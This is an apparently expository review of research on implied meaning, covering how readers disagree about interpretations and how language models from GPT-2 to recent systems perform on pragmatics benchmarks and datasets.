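Knowing what an expression means can also make its meaning seem more natural than it is. Keysar and Bridget Bly taught people an old idiom, "the goose hangs high". Some learned its real meaning, that the future looks promising, while others learned that the future looks gloomy. Both groups thought the meaning they had learned made more sense than the opposite, and that someone new to the idiom would be more likely to guess it. The clinicians who overestimated how many patients understand "HTN" may have had the same trouble, since it is hard to imagine seeing only letters once they bring hypertension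 to mind.

### Predicting what readers will write

Allein and colleagues trained GPT-2 and T5, two language models from 2019 that are now obsolete, to write interpretations like those of their readers. In one setup, the model received the sentence, the title, and one reader's attitude and judgments about character, and wrote that reader's interpretation. In the other, it received this information for all the readers and wrote all their interpretations together. Both setups gave the model much of what the readers disagreed about, which made the task easier than predicting disagreement from the sentence alone.

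T5 came closer than GPT-2 to what readers had written, with a best BLEU-1 score of about 32, compared with 13 for GPT-2. Two students with degrees in English linguistics then examined T5's and the readers' interpretations of 100 sentences. They rated the variety in each set of interpretations from 0 to 4, without knowing which sets people had written. One student gave T5's sets an average of 1.91 and the readers' sets 1.83, a negligible difference, while the other gave them 2.32 and 1.69.

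T5 could therefore produce as much variety as people, but not for the same sentences. The correlation between the variety in its sets and in the readers' sets was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. The students found the ratings difficult and agreed only modestly with each other (kappa of about 0.3), so a stronger relationship might have gone undetected. They also judged that a quarter to a third of T5's interpretations copied or merely paraphrased the sentence.

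The researchers hoped interpretations would help moderators find hostility hidden in polite wording. They tested this with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates what share of people would find a text toxic. The figures for readers come from the sentences used to train the models, while the figures for T5 come from a separate set.

| Share of sentences (%) | Readers | T5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one interpretation is more toxic than the sentence | 88.6 | 81.9 |
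| At least one is more toxic by 20 points or more | 14.7 | 4.9 |

The high figures in the first row are close to what chance would produce. If toxicity scores varied at random among a sentence and its five interpretations, one of the interpretations would score highest five times out of six, or 83 percent of the time. The readers' figure is only slightly above that, and T5's is slightly below.

The second row is better evidence that some readers brought out hostility that the wording had softened. But taking the highest of about five scores also makes large gaps more common, and the researchers do not report how often an interpretation was 20 points less toxic than the sentence. Of the 812 sentences that scored below 10 percent, only two or three (0.3 percent) had an interpretation that scored above 50 percent.

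T5 did no better than random selection at finding the sentences whose hidden hostility readers had noticed. It produced a much more toxic interpretation for 4.9 percent of all the test sentences, and for 4.8 percent of those where readers had produced one. It did better with attacks on people's identity, finding a third of the sentences that readers had, though there were probably few such sentences.

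T5 also generated hostile interpretations where readers had not. For the sentence "But the Democrats?", readers wrote versions such as "What about the democrats?", whereas T5 wrote that the author wondered whether the Democrats were incompetent. Allein and colleagues regard this as plausible and even creative. Relying on it would be risky for a moderator, because the insult may have come from the model. A high score shows that an interpretation sounds hostile, but a human reader may also have added the hostility.

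### When is a different reading a mistake?

One view, close to Grice's, is that an interpretation is correct if it captures what the writer meant. This fits how people talk about being misunderstood and lets a writer correct a reader. If the critic of the ANC opposes apartheid, the reader who wrote "Author is supporting apartheid" was wrong, no matter how many others would have read the sentence that way.

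A writer's intentions can be hard to establish. The writer of a forum post may never reply, may not have had a precise meaning in mind, or may have a reason to lie about it. Keysar quotes a letter of recommendation in which the referee writes that anybody who gets "this fellow to work for him" would be fortunate. This could be praise, or a warning that the man doesn't work. A referee who wanted to warn employers without saying so openly could choose such a sentence and later insist that it was praise.

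Allein and colleagues take the opposite position, arguing that human communication is too ambiguous for a single correct interpretation and that insisting on one hides how other people understand the sentence. They cite Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski, who asked many people whether one sentence followed from another. People still disagreed when the researchers collected more judgments and when they provided more context, so carelessness and missing information did not explain all of the disagreement. The range of likely readings matters for a moderator or a public-health writer whatever the author intended, because people act on what they understood.

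Taken too far, this position leaves no room for mistakes. A worker in a hurry, a reader who misses the word "not" and a reader with a different view of politics can all produce unusual interpretations, but only the last has a perspective worth preserving. Allein and colleagues partly accepted this when they removed rewordings unrelated to the original.

The two positions conflict less if a reading can be reasonable and still be wrong. Suppose the sentence about changing jobs leaves a 60 percent chance that the writer disapproves and a 40 percent chance that they approve. A careful reader who has to choose should say that the writer disapproves, and will be wrong 40 percent of the time. Another reader, who has seen many posts in favour of changing jobs, may start from different odds and reasonably conclude that the writer approves. Both have reasoned well, though at most one is right about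 the writer. The safest interpretation is that the writer has noticed the trend and is about to give an opinion on it.

Some different readings are compatible. "Adults are changing jobs for bigger paychecks" and a version that adds the writer's disapproval can both be true, since the second only adds to the first. The two readings of the ANC sentence differ more seriously, because one attributes support for apartheid to the writer and the other does not. Counting both cases as disagreement makes readers look more divided about the facts than they are.

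Researchers could separate some of these causes by asking the same people again. If readers give a different answer a week later, their first answer was partly chance. If they come to agree after seeing the whole post, they had lacked context. Disagreement that remains after both checks more likely comes from different beliefs or values, or from a writer who left the matter open. Allein and colleagues' readers each saw a sentence once, with only a title, so their data mixes all these causes.

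## How well language models recover what a text implies

Researchers who test models on implied meaning usually look for cases where readers agree, so that each question has a correct answer. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the reply is "I wore gloves", nearly everyone takes it to mean no, so a model that interprets it as yes is wrong.

The misunderstanding could have several causes. A reader needs to know that gloves prevent fingerprints and recall it without a reminder. The reader also has to judge that the speaker expects the listener to know it, because otherwise the remark about gloves would only change the subject. A language model can have the relevant fact and fail to apply it, as when GPT-3 missed the hidden meaning of many of the dogwhistles that Mendelsohn and colleagues studied until the instructions included some help. A model can also apply a fact correctly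 and still misjudge whether the writer and reader share it.

Most tests mix these abilities. A question such as "What does the speaker mean?" signals that there is something to work out, whereas someone reading a forum post has to notice this without being prompted.

### Indirect answers and hidden requests

The exchange about gloves comes from *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022), which tested models on 600 short conversations in which a reply implies yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party on Friday and he says he has to work. The researchers wrote two versions of each conversation, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". Most models were marked correct if they gave the right version a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 percent, and twenty people averaged 86.2 percent.

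Models trained only to predict text scored between 51 and 61 percent without examples. GPT-4, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, scored 81.8 percent. Given five examples of step-by-step reasoning, it reached 86.5 percent, which closed the gap between models and the average person on this test in 2023.

In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told, "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus, but an unreliable one. GPT-4 got this wrong with all six wordings of the test, but got it right with five of the six when it reasoned first. The examples it was given contained nothing about buses, so it must already have had the knowledge it needed.

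Results from two versions of a Cohere model also suggest that applying knowledge was the harder part. With five examples, the basic version scored 65.1 percent and the version with further training on instructions scored 75.4 percent. Both had learned from the same original text, so the basic version probably didn't lack facts about parties and work. But without examples, the instruction-trained version scored only 60.2 percent. Examples labelled yes or no at random helped it as much as correctly labelled ones, so part of its difficulty was with the format of the test.

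*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested language models and people on seven kinds of task, including irony, metaphor, white lies and indirect requests. In one story, Nate is heading for the door when his wife gestures towards a full garbage bag and asks whether he is going out. The model has to choose what she means from four options. On some tasks, the largest models did nearly as well as the 374 people who took the same test, but they did worst on humour, irony and replies that pointedly avoid a question. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, picked the right punchline for a joke only 55 percent of the time.

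When that model was wrong, it usually chose the literal meaning. It and two other models still did reasonably well on most tasks after the researchers shuffled the words of each story. This suggests that they relied partly on matching words such as "garbage" to the answer options, without following who said what to whom. The researchers did not test people on the shuffled stories, though people would presumably have found them much harder.

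Newer models make a different kind of mistake on *DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026), which tests how a question's meaning changes with the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" might be a simple inquiry, but when a timid guest says it to a host sitting beside an open window, it means "Please close the window." GPT-4o wrote most of the situations, and annotators chose each question's meaning from five options. The table shows results for the 400 hardest items.

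| | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 62 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 58 |
| People | 88 |

The 21-point difference between people and o3 is a poor estimate of the general gap. Arai and Ren kept an item only if at least four of five annotators agreed, and then treated the majority's choice as the correct answer. If people's score of 88 percent comes from the same annotators, it could not have been below 80. They also chose hard items partly because models and annotators disagreed about them, which lowers the models' scores. On the full annotated set, GPT-4o got 82 percent right.

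In some of their errors, these models inferred more than the situation supported, whereas the models in Hu and colleagues' study tended to infer too little. In one situation, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent looks sheepish while asking a child to turn down the music, and a model took the request as an apology.

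More detailed instructions helped the smallest models most and larger models little or not at all. GPT-5 Nano's score on the full set rose from 41 to 73 percent when its instructions included steps such as considering the question, the situation and the speaker's intention in turn. The instructions added no background knowledge, so much of the model's difficulty was in using what it already knew.

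### Writing out what a text implies

Hoyle, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Decompositions of Implicit Content Enable Better Text Representations*, had a model write out the implied meaning of a text instead of picking it from multiple-choice options. In their example, the slogan "Build the wall!" communicates opinions, such as that the United States should limit immigration. To understand the slogan, people also need to know that the country shares a border with Mexico, but the speaker assumes this knowledge rather than communicating it.

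The researchers first wrote out by hand what a few texts stated and implied. They gave these examples to text-davinci-003, another version of GPT-3.5, and asked it to do the same for new texts in short, simple sentences. For "Build the wall!", such a list might include "A US border wall will reduce border crossings."

Eighty crowdworkers then judged the model's sentences for a sample of texts that included tweets by US senators and public comments on COVID-19 vaccines for children. They rated between 85 and 93 percent of the sentences as at least probably reasonable, depending on the type. A political scientist who checked 15 implied statements from the senators' tweets found 12 at least probably reasonable, two ambiguous and one probably not reasonable.

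The crowdworkers also judged whether each sentence added anything to the original text. They found new information in only 40 percent of the statements that were supposed to be implied, compared with 15 percent of paraphrases and 7 percent of statements that were supposed to be explicit. The ratings don't show whether the writer meant what the model added, or whether the model missed something important. A supporter of the wall might want it as a symbol and doubt that it would stop anyone, yet readers could still find the statement about border crossings reasonable.

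Hoyle and colleagues also tested whether the extra statements improve computer measurements of how similar two texts are. Programs often turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is close to 1 for very similar texts. The researchers joined each text's embedding to the average embedding of the model's statements about it. If two tweets have a similarity of 0.2 in their original wording and 0.8 in the statements, their combined similarity is about 0.5. Tweets that make the same point in different words can therefore score as more similar.

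The table shows how well the computed similarities correlated with people's judgments.

| Texts compared | Original only | With explicit statements | With implied statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (Argument Facets) | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Arguments (BWS) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Arguments (UKP) | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Tweets | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| General sentences (SICK-R) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
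| General sentences (STS-B) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Using implied statements brought the model's judgments closer to people's for arguments, but moved them further away for plain descriptions. For example, from "A person is mixing a pot of rice", the model inferred "The person is preparing food." This is true, but it would also be true of someone slicing bread, so it makes different scenes look alike.

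Explicit statements helped with arguments about as much as implied ones, so some of the improvement may come from simpler wording. Hoyle and colleagues point out that the two kinds were hard to tell apart in arguments. For one text, the model listed "The minimum wage should be higher than $7.25" as explicit and "The current minimum wage is insufficient" as implied.

They also used the method to sort 10,000 of the comments on vaccines into themes. People reviewed groups of the model's statements faster than groups of whole comments, and found the statement groups more distinct from one another. The method can be useful even when it doesn't recover exactly what each writer meant. The results also show that a 2022 model could state many plausible implications on request. They don't show whether the model would use those implications unasked, because every request came with instructions and worked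 examples.

### Supplying a missing fact without a request

*Do large language models and humans have similar behaviors in causal inference* (Hong, Ryzhova and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 21 stories about everyday activities. In one, Anne bakes a cake and adds star-shaped sprinkles at the end. Before that, she gets out the cake decorations in one version and realises she has none in another. The third version doesn't mention decorations before the sprinkles.

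The researchers timed 251 people as they read the stories one passage at a time. People spent roughly 23 percent longer on the passage about sprinkles after reading that Anne had no decorations than after reading that she got some out. When the story didn't mention decorations, they were not significantly slower. They seem to have had no trouble assuming that someone who decorates a cake has something to decorate it with.

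For models, the researchers measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a word a low probability:

surprisal = −log *P*(word | preceding text)

With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Rohde's entropy is the average surprisal of all possible outcomes.

In the larger models, including GPT-3.5, surprisal rose when the sprinkles contradicted the earlier text. But when the story didn't mention decorations, surprisal was much higher than when Anne had got them out, and no lower than in the contradictory version. In one version of GPT-3, it was higher than in the contradictory version. Hong and colleagues suggest that the words "cake decorations" alone make sprinkles more likely, even in a sentence that says there are no decorations.

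In a follow-up, a later version of GPT-3.5 correctly answered more than 90 percent of direct questions about whether items such as the decorations were available, so it evidently processed the statement that Anne had none. The larger models' results are therefore less likely to have come from a simple failure to process negation.

But surprisal and reading time don't measure quite the same thing. A person who did not expect sprinkles might still accept them at once because they fit the story. A model's surprisal is high for any word it would not have predicted, even one it could easily interpret afterwards. The results also don't go beyond GPT-3.5, because OpenAI did not make the necessary probabilities available for GPT-4.

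### When stored knowledge overrides the text

Knowledge that usually helps readers can also distract a model from what a text says. *Locke's Holiday* (Søgaard, 2021) includes the passage "Washington is a number. Boston is a city." Asked what Washington is, two systems answered "a city". In another passage, Queen Elizabeth cries "My kingdom for a cough drop", and the same systems answered that she wanted her kingdom.

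Søgaard wrote 20 such passages and replaced their main words to generate 11,699 more, a collection called AUTO-LOCKE. Four reading systems from that period gave exactly the right answer 10 to 30 percent of the time, but scored 59 to 87 percent on a standard test based on Wikipedia. Three people answered each of the 20 original questions, and none of their 60 answers was wrong.

Part of the difficulty came from misleading words elsewhere in the passage. When Søgaard replaced them with unrelated words, one system's score on the simplest kind of passage rose from 15 to 21 percent. Søgaard attributes the still low score mainly to the conflict with common beliefs.

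The generated passages are odd in other ways too. One reads "Ranch is a lobe. Vineyard is an inn." People were tested only on the 20 original passages, so we don't know how they would have done on the generated ones. The test also lacked a matching set of equally short passages that agree with common knowledge, such as "Washington is a city. Seven is a number." If the systems had failed on those as well, what they had learned about Washington could not explain the failures.

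Søgaard compares these errors to belief bias in people, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. Someone might accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because roses are flowers. But the same reasoning would show that cats are flowers, since cats need water too. The systems in Søgaard's study got wrong what the text itself stated, rather than what follows from it, and people rarely do that with such short sentences.

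A closer human parallel is the Indian reader who remembered an American bride's heirloom dress as old and out of fashion. Like the systems, that reader replaced information in the text with something more familiar. But the reader was recalling a whole letter, while the systems had two short sentences in front of them.

Søgaard's systems are long obsolete and could answer only by copying a phrase from the passage, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. However, there is recent evidence that newer models can also overlook unexpected wording.

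### Settling on a familiar reading

In October 2026, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues tested 17 models for *The LALA Benchmark* on 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Experts gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully and accurately it covered the question's ideal answer, and the researchers converted the averages to percentages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 72.3 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.9 percent.

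Models often gave a familiar interpretation without accounting for the exact wording. One question presents an argument that looks valid but moves from a statement about the past to a conclusion about the future. Thirteen of the 17 models received only partial credit, and models often identified the usual pattern without explaining the change of tense.

Another question quotes Othello's speech beginning "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona. Othello has no such suspicions at this point in the play, and "wretch" is a term of affection. A model that accepts the question's false assumption may write a fluent essay about jealousy. The 17 models averaged 25.4 percent on the 20 questions with misleading assumptions or deliberately altered wording.

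In a third example, someone says they have a lot of backstory to explain, and a friend replies, "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". DeepSeek R1 answered that the friend didn't want to hear it, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that the friend did. Gemini mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but dismissed it. Full credit required explaining both meanings.

That requirement is debatable. People often say "drop" for "release" in current slang, so Gemini's reading may well be more likely. A reader who has to reply to the friend needs a best guess, whereas a literary scholar may prefer to keep both readings open. The stronger criticism is that both models also described the friend's mood, one as impatient and the other as friendly, though the four words establish neither. This resembles the errors Arai and Ren found, in which models inferred more than the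 situation supported.

No people took the test, so the scores do not measure how models compare with ordinary readers. Many questions also require specialist knowledge, and explaining a sentence as a linguist would is harder than understanding it. Someone could fully understand "Drop the lore man" in conversation and still score 1 out of 2 for explaining it.

Some low scores had other causes. Six of Claude Fable 5's answers were blank and counted as zero. Counting only the questions that every model answered raised its score to 73.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol took a rewritten version of Hamlet's "To be, or not to be" speech as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice. It applied a sensible rule for responding to such statements but misjudged what the person wanted.

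Foster and colleagues also compared two models with their base versions, which had learned to predict text but lacked the later training that prepares a model to answer questions. The base version of DeepSeek V3 scored 2.7 percent, and the finished model scored 40.5 percent. The researchers conclude that later training adds separate linguistic skills without producing a general ability to interpret language. The low base scores are weak evidence for this, because a base model may continue a question instead of answering it, and the base versions also had shorter output limits.

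### What two people both take for granted

Unlike the tests above, the one in *Views Are My Own, but Also Yours* (Soubki, Murzaku and colleagues, 2024) deals directly with what people assume they share. It uses recorded telephone calls and is called Common-ToM, after common ground and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. In one call, A asks B, "And now are you not smoking?" and B answers, "No. I am smoking." Only B knows that B smokes until the answer makes it common ground.

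Annotators had already marked what each speaker believed and what each assumed was shared at every point in four calls. The researchers used these labels to generate yes-or-no questions with up to three layers of belief, such as whether B believes that A believes that B is not smoking. Guessing would score about 50 percent.

| Correct (%) | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
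| GPT-3.5 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 53.0 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4 | 65.5 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 63.4 |
| Program that tracks beliefs | 70.4 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 71.0 |
| People | 85.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 80.0 |

GPT-3.5 was barely better than a program that always answers "no", which would score 54 percent. People did worse as the layers increased, as Clark and Marshall would have expected, but the human scores come from just two graduate students and 60 questions. Each layer had 20 questions, so each drop, from 85 to 80 to 75 percent, is a difference of one question. The margin of error on the overall human score is about ten points either way.

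The special program was a small language model that labelled each speaker's beliefs and then applied fixed rules to answer the questions. Tracking beliefs explicitly may well help, but the program also had an advantage because the researchers had used the same rules to produce the correct answers. One rule was that anyone who believes something is certainly true also believes it is possibly true. GPT-4 and the students had to guess how to treat such cases.

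Accuracy on separate questions can also hide inconsistency. A small model called Mistral answered every question about a statement correctly only 20 percent of the time. After training on three of the four calls, it did so 61 percent of the time on the fourth, although its accuracy on individual questions rose by only about three points. Before training, many of its correct answers evidently did not come from a coherent picture of what the speakers believed.

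GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this is not evidence about the best models of 2026. The test also has the model interpret a conversation between other people, whereas a chatbot takes part in the conversation and can ask when it is unsure what its user takes for granted.

### Checking or presuming

People often misjudge what a stranger wants to know. Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, studied 500 questions from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for questions of any kind. One person asked why the TI-84, a school calculator, is still "so huge" when a phone can do much more. Someone took "huge" to mean popular and explained why teachers like the calculator, but the person who asked had meant bulky.

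The researchers had two models list possible interpretations of each question, then used another model to check which interpretations each answer addressed. On average, people's answers covered 44 percent of the listed interpretations and answers from 12 models covered 77 percent, although the models were limited to five sentences. People tended to pick one interpretation and correct it later if necessary, while the models tended to address most of the possibilities at once.

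This may be consistent with the LALA results, where models settled on one reading too quickly, because an answer can cover several interpretations without the model detecting the ambiguity. The researchers counted an interpretation as covered if the answer contained information relevant to it. A general paragraph about stop signs could cover their history, their safety and the rules for placing them, even if the model did nothing to determine which one the person cared about.

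The comparison may also exaggerate the difference. The list of interpretations came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and a version of Google's Gemma, and models from both companies were among those tested. Independent judges considered only 76 percent of a sample of the interpretations reasonable. People on Reddit can also see what others have written and have no reason to repeat it.

Models sometimes covered more possibilities without giving more weight to the likely one. When someone asked "Why can't I get drunk?", people mostly discussed how the asker was drinking, while models discussed the legal drinking age and medicines that interact with alcohol. The question presupposes that the asker has tried to get drunk and failed, so they probably weren't asking about the legal age.

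Some people answering on Reddit checked what a question meant before answering it. When someone asked whether a siren's tone depends on the vehicle's speed, one person first asked whether they meant the way it sounds higher as the vehicle approaches. The asker actually meant how the driver triggers different sounds. This is grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, but it is rare on the forum. On the posts the researchers examined, the asker replied to only 7 percent of comments. About a fifth of those replies made clear whether the answer had helped, so roughly 1.5 percent of comments got useful feedback.

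Chatbot users can reply immediately, so a model could reasonably check its assumptions with them more often than a stranger on Reddit could. The models in this study couldn't do this, because each exchange ended after one short answer. Letting them ask one question first, and then scoring the answer by what the person wanted, would show whether they can recognize when their assumptions need checking.

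## What evaluation datasets measure and leave out

SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles, was for years a standard test of whether computers could read. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein, 2022) quotes a SQuAD question about where the author of *Thoughts on Machiavelli* was born. According to the passage, Leo Strauss wrote the book and was born in Germany. Someone who has never heard of Strauss can answer the question because the passage contains all the information needed.

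Designers of many reading-comprehension datasets try to keep out questions that readers could answer differently. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?*, Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues (2022) hired only crowdworkers who had shown that they could write unambiguous multiple-choice questions. Two other workers then answered each of the 4,340 questions. Both chose the writer's answer for 65.7 percent of them, and at least one did for 90.3 percent. The researchers discarded the questions for which neither did. People scored 87.4 percent on the remaining questions, and 93.1 percent on those where both checkers had agreed with the writer.

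Filtering out disputed questions probably removes some that were badly written, but it would also remove sentences that readers interpret differently because they know different things. CASI, a collection of clinical abbreviations, also narrows the task by listing the possible meanings in advance.

Tests of inference let annotators use more background knowledge. In 2006 Ido Dagan and colleagues defined one text as following from another if a typical reader of the second, given "common background knowledge", would infer that the first was most likely true. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes the argument over this phrase. Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules about how much world knowledge annotators could use, while Christopher Manning preferred to let untrained people judge as they normally would. Later datasets have mostly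 followed Manning, so each annotator decides what counts as common knowledge, and the dataset usually records only the resulting label.

### The fairness argument

People who write tests for schools and universities exclude specialised knowledge to keep the tests fair. The American testing organisation ETS argues in its *Guidelines for Developing Fair Tests and Communications* (2022) that a test should measure the intended ability, or construct, equally well for every group that takes it. For example, pupils who can multiply but never learned the metric system may get a multiplication question wrong if it asks how many metres there are in 1.8 kilometres. If one group knows less about metric units, the question puts that group at a disadvantage. The same question would be fair in a test of metric conversion.

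ETS wants any background information a reading question requires to be in the passage or common knowledge among test takers. Test writers may assume that adults know "senator", "judge" and "ball", but not "filibuster", "subpoena" or "bunt". They should also avoid irony, American slang and politics, cryptic references and upsetting topics such as abortion, unless the test needs them. A reading test that followed this advice would contain nothing like the complaint about "BLM" or the remark about the judge.

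Recht and Leslie's baseball experiment supports the advice. Poor readers who knew the game did better on the passage than good readers who didn't. A school that used such a passage to decide who needed help with reading would have picked the wrong children.

NAEP, which tests samples of American pupils, planned to introduce a new reading framework in 2026. Under this framework, questions should not depend on subject knowledge from outside the text. A document from its governing board, NAGB (2021), mentions only glossaries and short introductions as aids under consideration for unfamiliar topics. A glossary entry for "BLM" would help every pupil equally, but pupils would no longer need to recognise the abbreviation themselves.

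Critics reply that every passage requires some background knowledge. In *What Do Reading Comprehension Tests Measure?*, the American educationist E. D. Hirsch argues that reading tests measure broad general knowledge, so pupils can prepare only by learning to read many kinds of text well. Core Knowledge, the organisation Hirsch founded, objected to the word "common" in an earlier version of the ETS guidelines, because children from richer homes learn much of this knowledge outside school, while many from poorer homes have had no chance to learn it. *How Much Knowledge Is Too Little?* found that students who knew more about ecology did better on a comprehension test about it, especially above the knowledge threshold, which is consistent with this objection.

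Core Knowledge accepts that the tests measure reading accurately, because reading requires background knowledge. It objects to judging schools by the scores before pupils have had a chance to learn the knowledge the tests require. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) likewise says that access to a test's content is not enough, because test takers also need access to learning.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because ETS allows any material that a test needs to measure its construct, including irony in a question about a political cartoon. If a test is meant to show whether people can work out what a writer leaves unsaid, social references are part of the construct, and leaving them out would make the test less valid. Fairness to pupils is also no reason to remove social references from a test for language models, because a low score isn't unfair to a model. But a researcher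 who wants to know why a model failed still has to separate missing knowledge from poor inference, and few datasets make this possible.

### One correct answer where readers divide

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 53.4 percent offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, 32.4 percent compared models with people, and 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare scores. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (about 0.52 on a scale like kappa).

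Most benchmarks count one answer to each question as correct. To test whether this makes sense for inference, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 500 pairs of sentences from five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people. Each person used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. If people disagreed only because of carelessness or small differences in confidence, their answers should have clustered around one point, but for 20 percent of the pairs they formed two substantial groups. In one case, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

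The original labels matched the new majority for 65 to 79 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset. Some of the mismatches may come from converting slider positions into labels, since an answer just short of the cut-off counts as a different label. Even so, a model could lose many points by giving the answer most people would give.

A small example shows how the scoring method changes the result. Suppose five readers judge "Do people even know why Lenin abandoned Socialism?", and three call it rhetorical and two informational. Under a majority label, "rhetorical" is correct and "informational" is wrong. Cross-entropy instead compares the model's probabilities with the way the readers divided:

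cross-entropy = −Σ *p* log₂ *q*

where *p* is the share of readers who gave an answer and *q* is the probability the model gave it. Lower is better. A model that is 95 percent sure the question is rhetorical scores −0.6 log₂ 0.95 − 0.4 log₂ 0.05, which is 0.04 + 1.73, or 1.77 bits. The last column gives a simpler measure, the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the model's probabilities and the readers' shares.

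| Model's probabilities (rhetorical, informational) | Majority label | Cross-entropy (bits) | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 40% | right | 0.97 | 0 |
| 95%, 5% | right | 1.77 | 0.70 |
| 45%, 55% | wrong | 1.04 | 0.30 |

The first two models score equally well against the majority label, and the third fails. The third scores much better than the second on both of the other measures, because the second assigned almost no probability to an answer that two of the five readers gave.

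The majority label also depends partly on which readers happen to be on the panel. If 60 percent of all readers would call the question rhetorical, a random panel of five would have a majority for "informational" 32 percent of the time. Distribution measures don't remove this problem. When three readers out of five choose a label, the share of all readers who would choose it could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

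### Missing context, rough labels and shortcuts

Datasets often present sentences without their surrounding text, and adding that text can make readers disagree more. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski replaced one word in each of a set of Wikipedia sentences and asked people whether the new sentence followed from the original. Some people saw only the two words, some saw both sentences, and others also saw the original paragraph. The variance of their answers rose with each addition, from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. People who saw only the words mostly agreed that boating might or might not involve picnicking. Among those who read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it didn't involve picnicking, while a smaller group remained neutral.

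Part of the increase in variance may be fatigue, since a paragraph takes more effort to read than two words. Fatigue should scatter answers rather than divide people into groups, so it probably doesn't explain why the measure of division rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences. But that measure hardly changed from sentences to paragraphs (0.22), so the last increase in variance could well be noise. Context can still settle what a particular phrase refers to, such as "once again" in the remark about the judge, but dataset designers can't assume that a longer excerpt will produce a single answer.

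Labels can also be wrong from the start if researchers assign them by rule of thumb, as Oraby and colleagues did for rhetorical questions. We can estimate how many labels one plausible rule would get wrong by using the Reddit questions that Ikumariegbe and colleagues labelled by hand. The rule labels a "why" question informational if it ends the comment and rhetorical if it doesn't. It would mislabel 43 percent of the informational questions and 9 percent of the rhetorical ones, or about 23 percent overall. A model that only checked a question's position would still score 100 percent against these labels.

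Even when the labels are correct, a model may find the right answer without understanding the passage. Ray Choudhury and colleagues point out that the question about Strauss asks "where", so the answer must be a place, and "Germany" is the place nearest to the word "born". A model could use these clues to answer correctly without identifying who wrote the book.

Sugawara and colleagues tried to collect questions that are hard to answer with such shortcuts. Half of their question writers immediately saw a reading model's answer and had up to three attempts to write a question the model got wrong. The table compares people with eight other models.

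| Correct (%) | Ordinary questions | Questions written to fool a model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| Average of eight models | 81.6 | 67.4 |

The questions written to fool one model were also much harder for the other models, but only slightly harder for people. This could be because the models rely on the same shortcuts or because they share weaknesses, such as difficulty with numbers. The models date from about 2019 to 2021, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Writing questions to fool a particular model can also bias a test towards that model's quirks or exclude some kinds of question.

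### Annotators and familiar test items

A model can agree well with one group of people and hardly at all with another. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers. One language model's ratings had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did.

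A paper that reports only "agreement with humans" leaves out who the annotators were. This matters even more for implied meaning, because different annotators share different common ground with the writer. The abbreviation "HTN" (hypertension) would seem easy if clinicians annotated it and hard if heart-failure patients did. Annotators from one country or profession can agree closely and still misrepresent how the intended audience reads a text.

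A high score can also reflect familiarity with the test. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2 percent of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models may have seen in training. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 questions from six well-known benchmarks and on five rewordings of each question, written by GPT-4o mini. Scores fell significantly on the rewordings, although the models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

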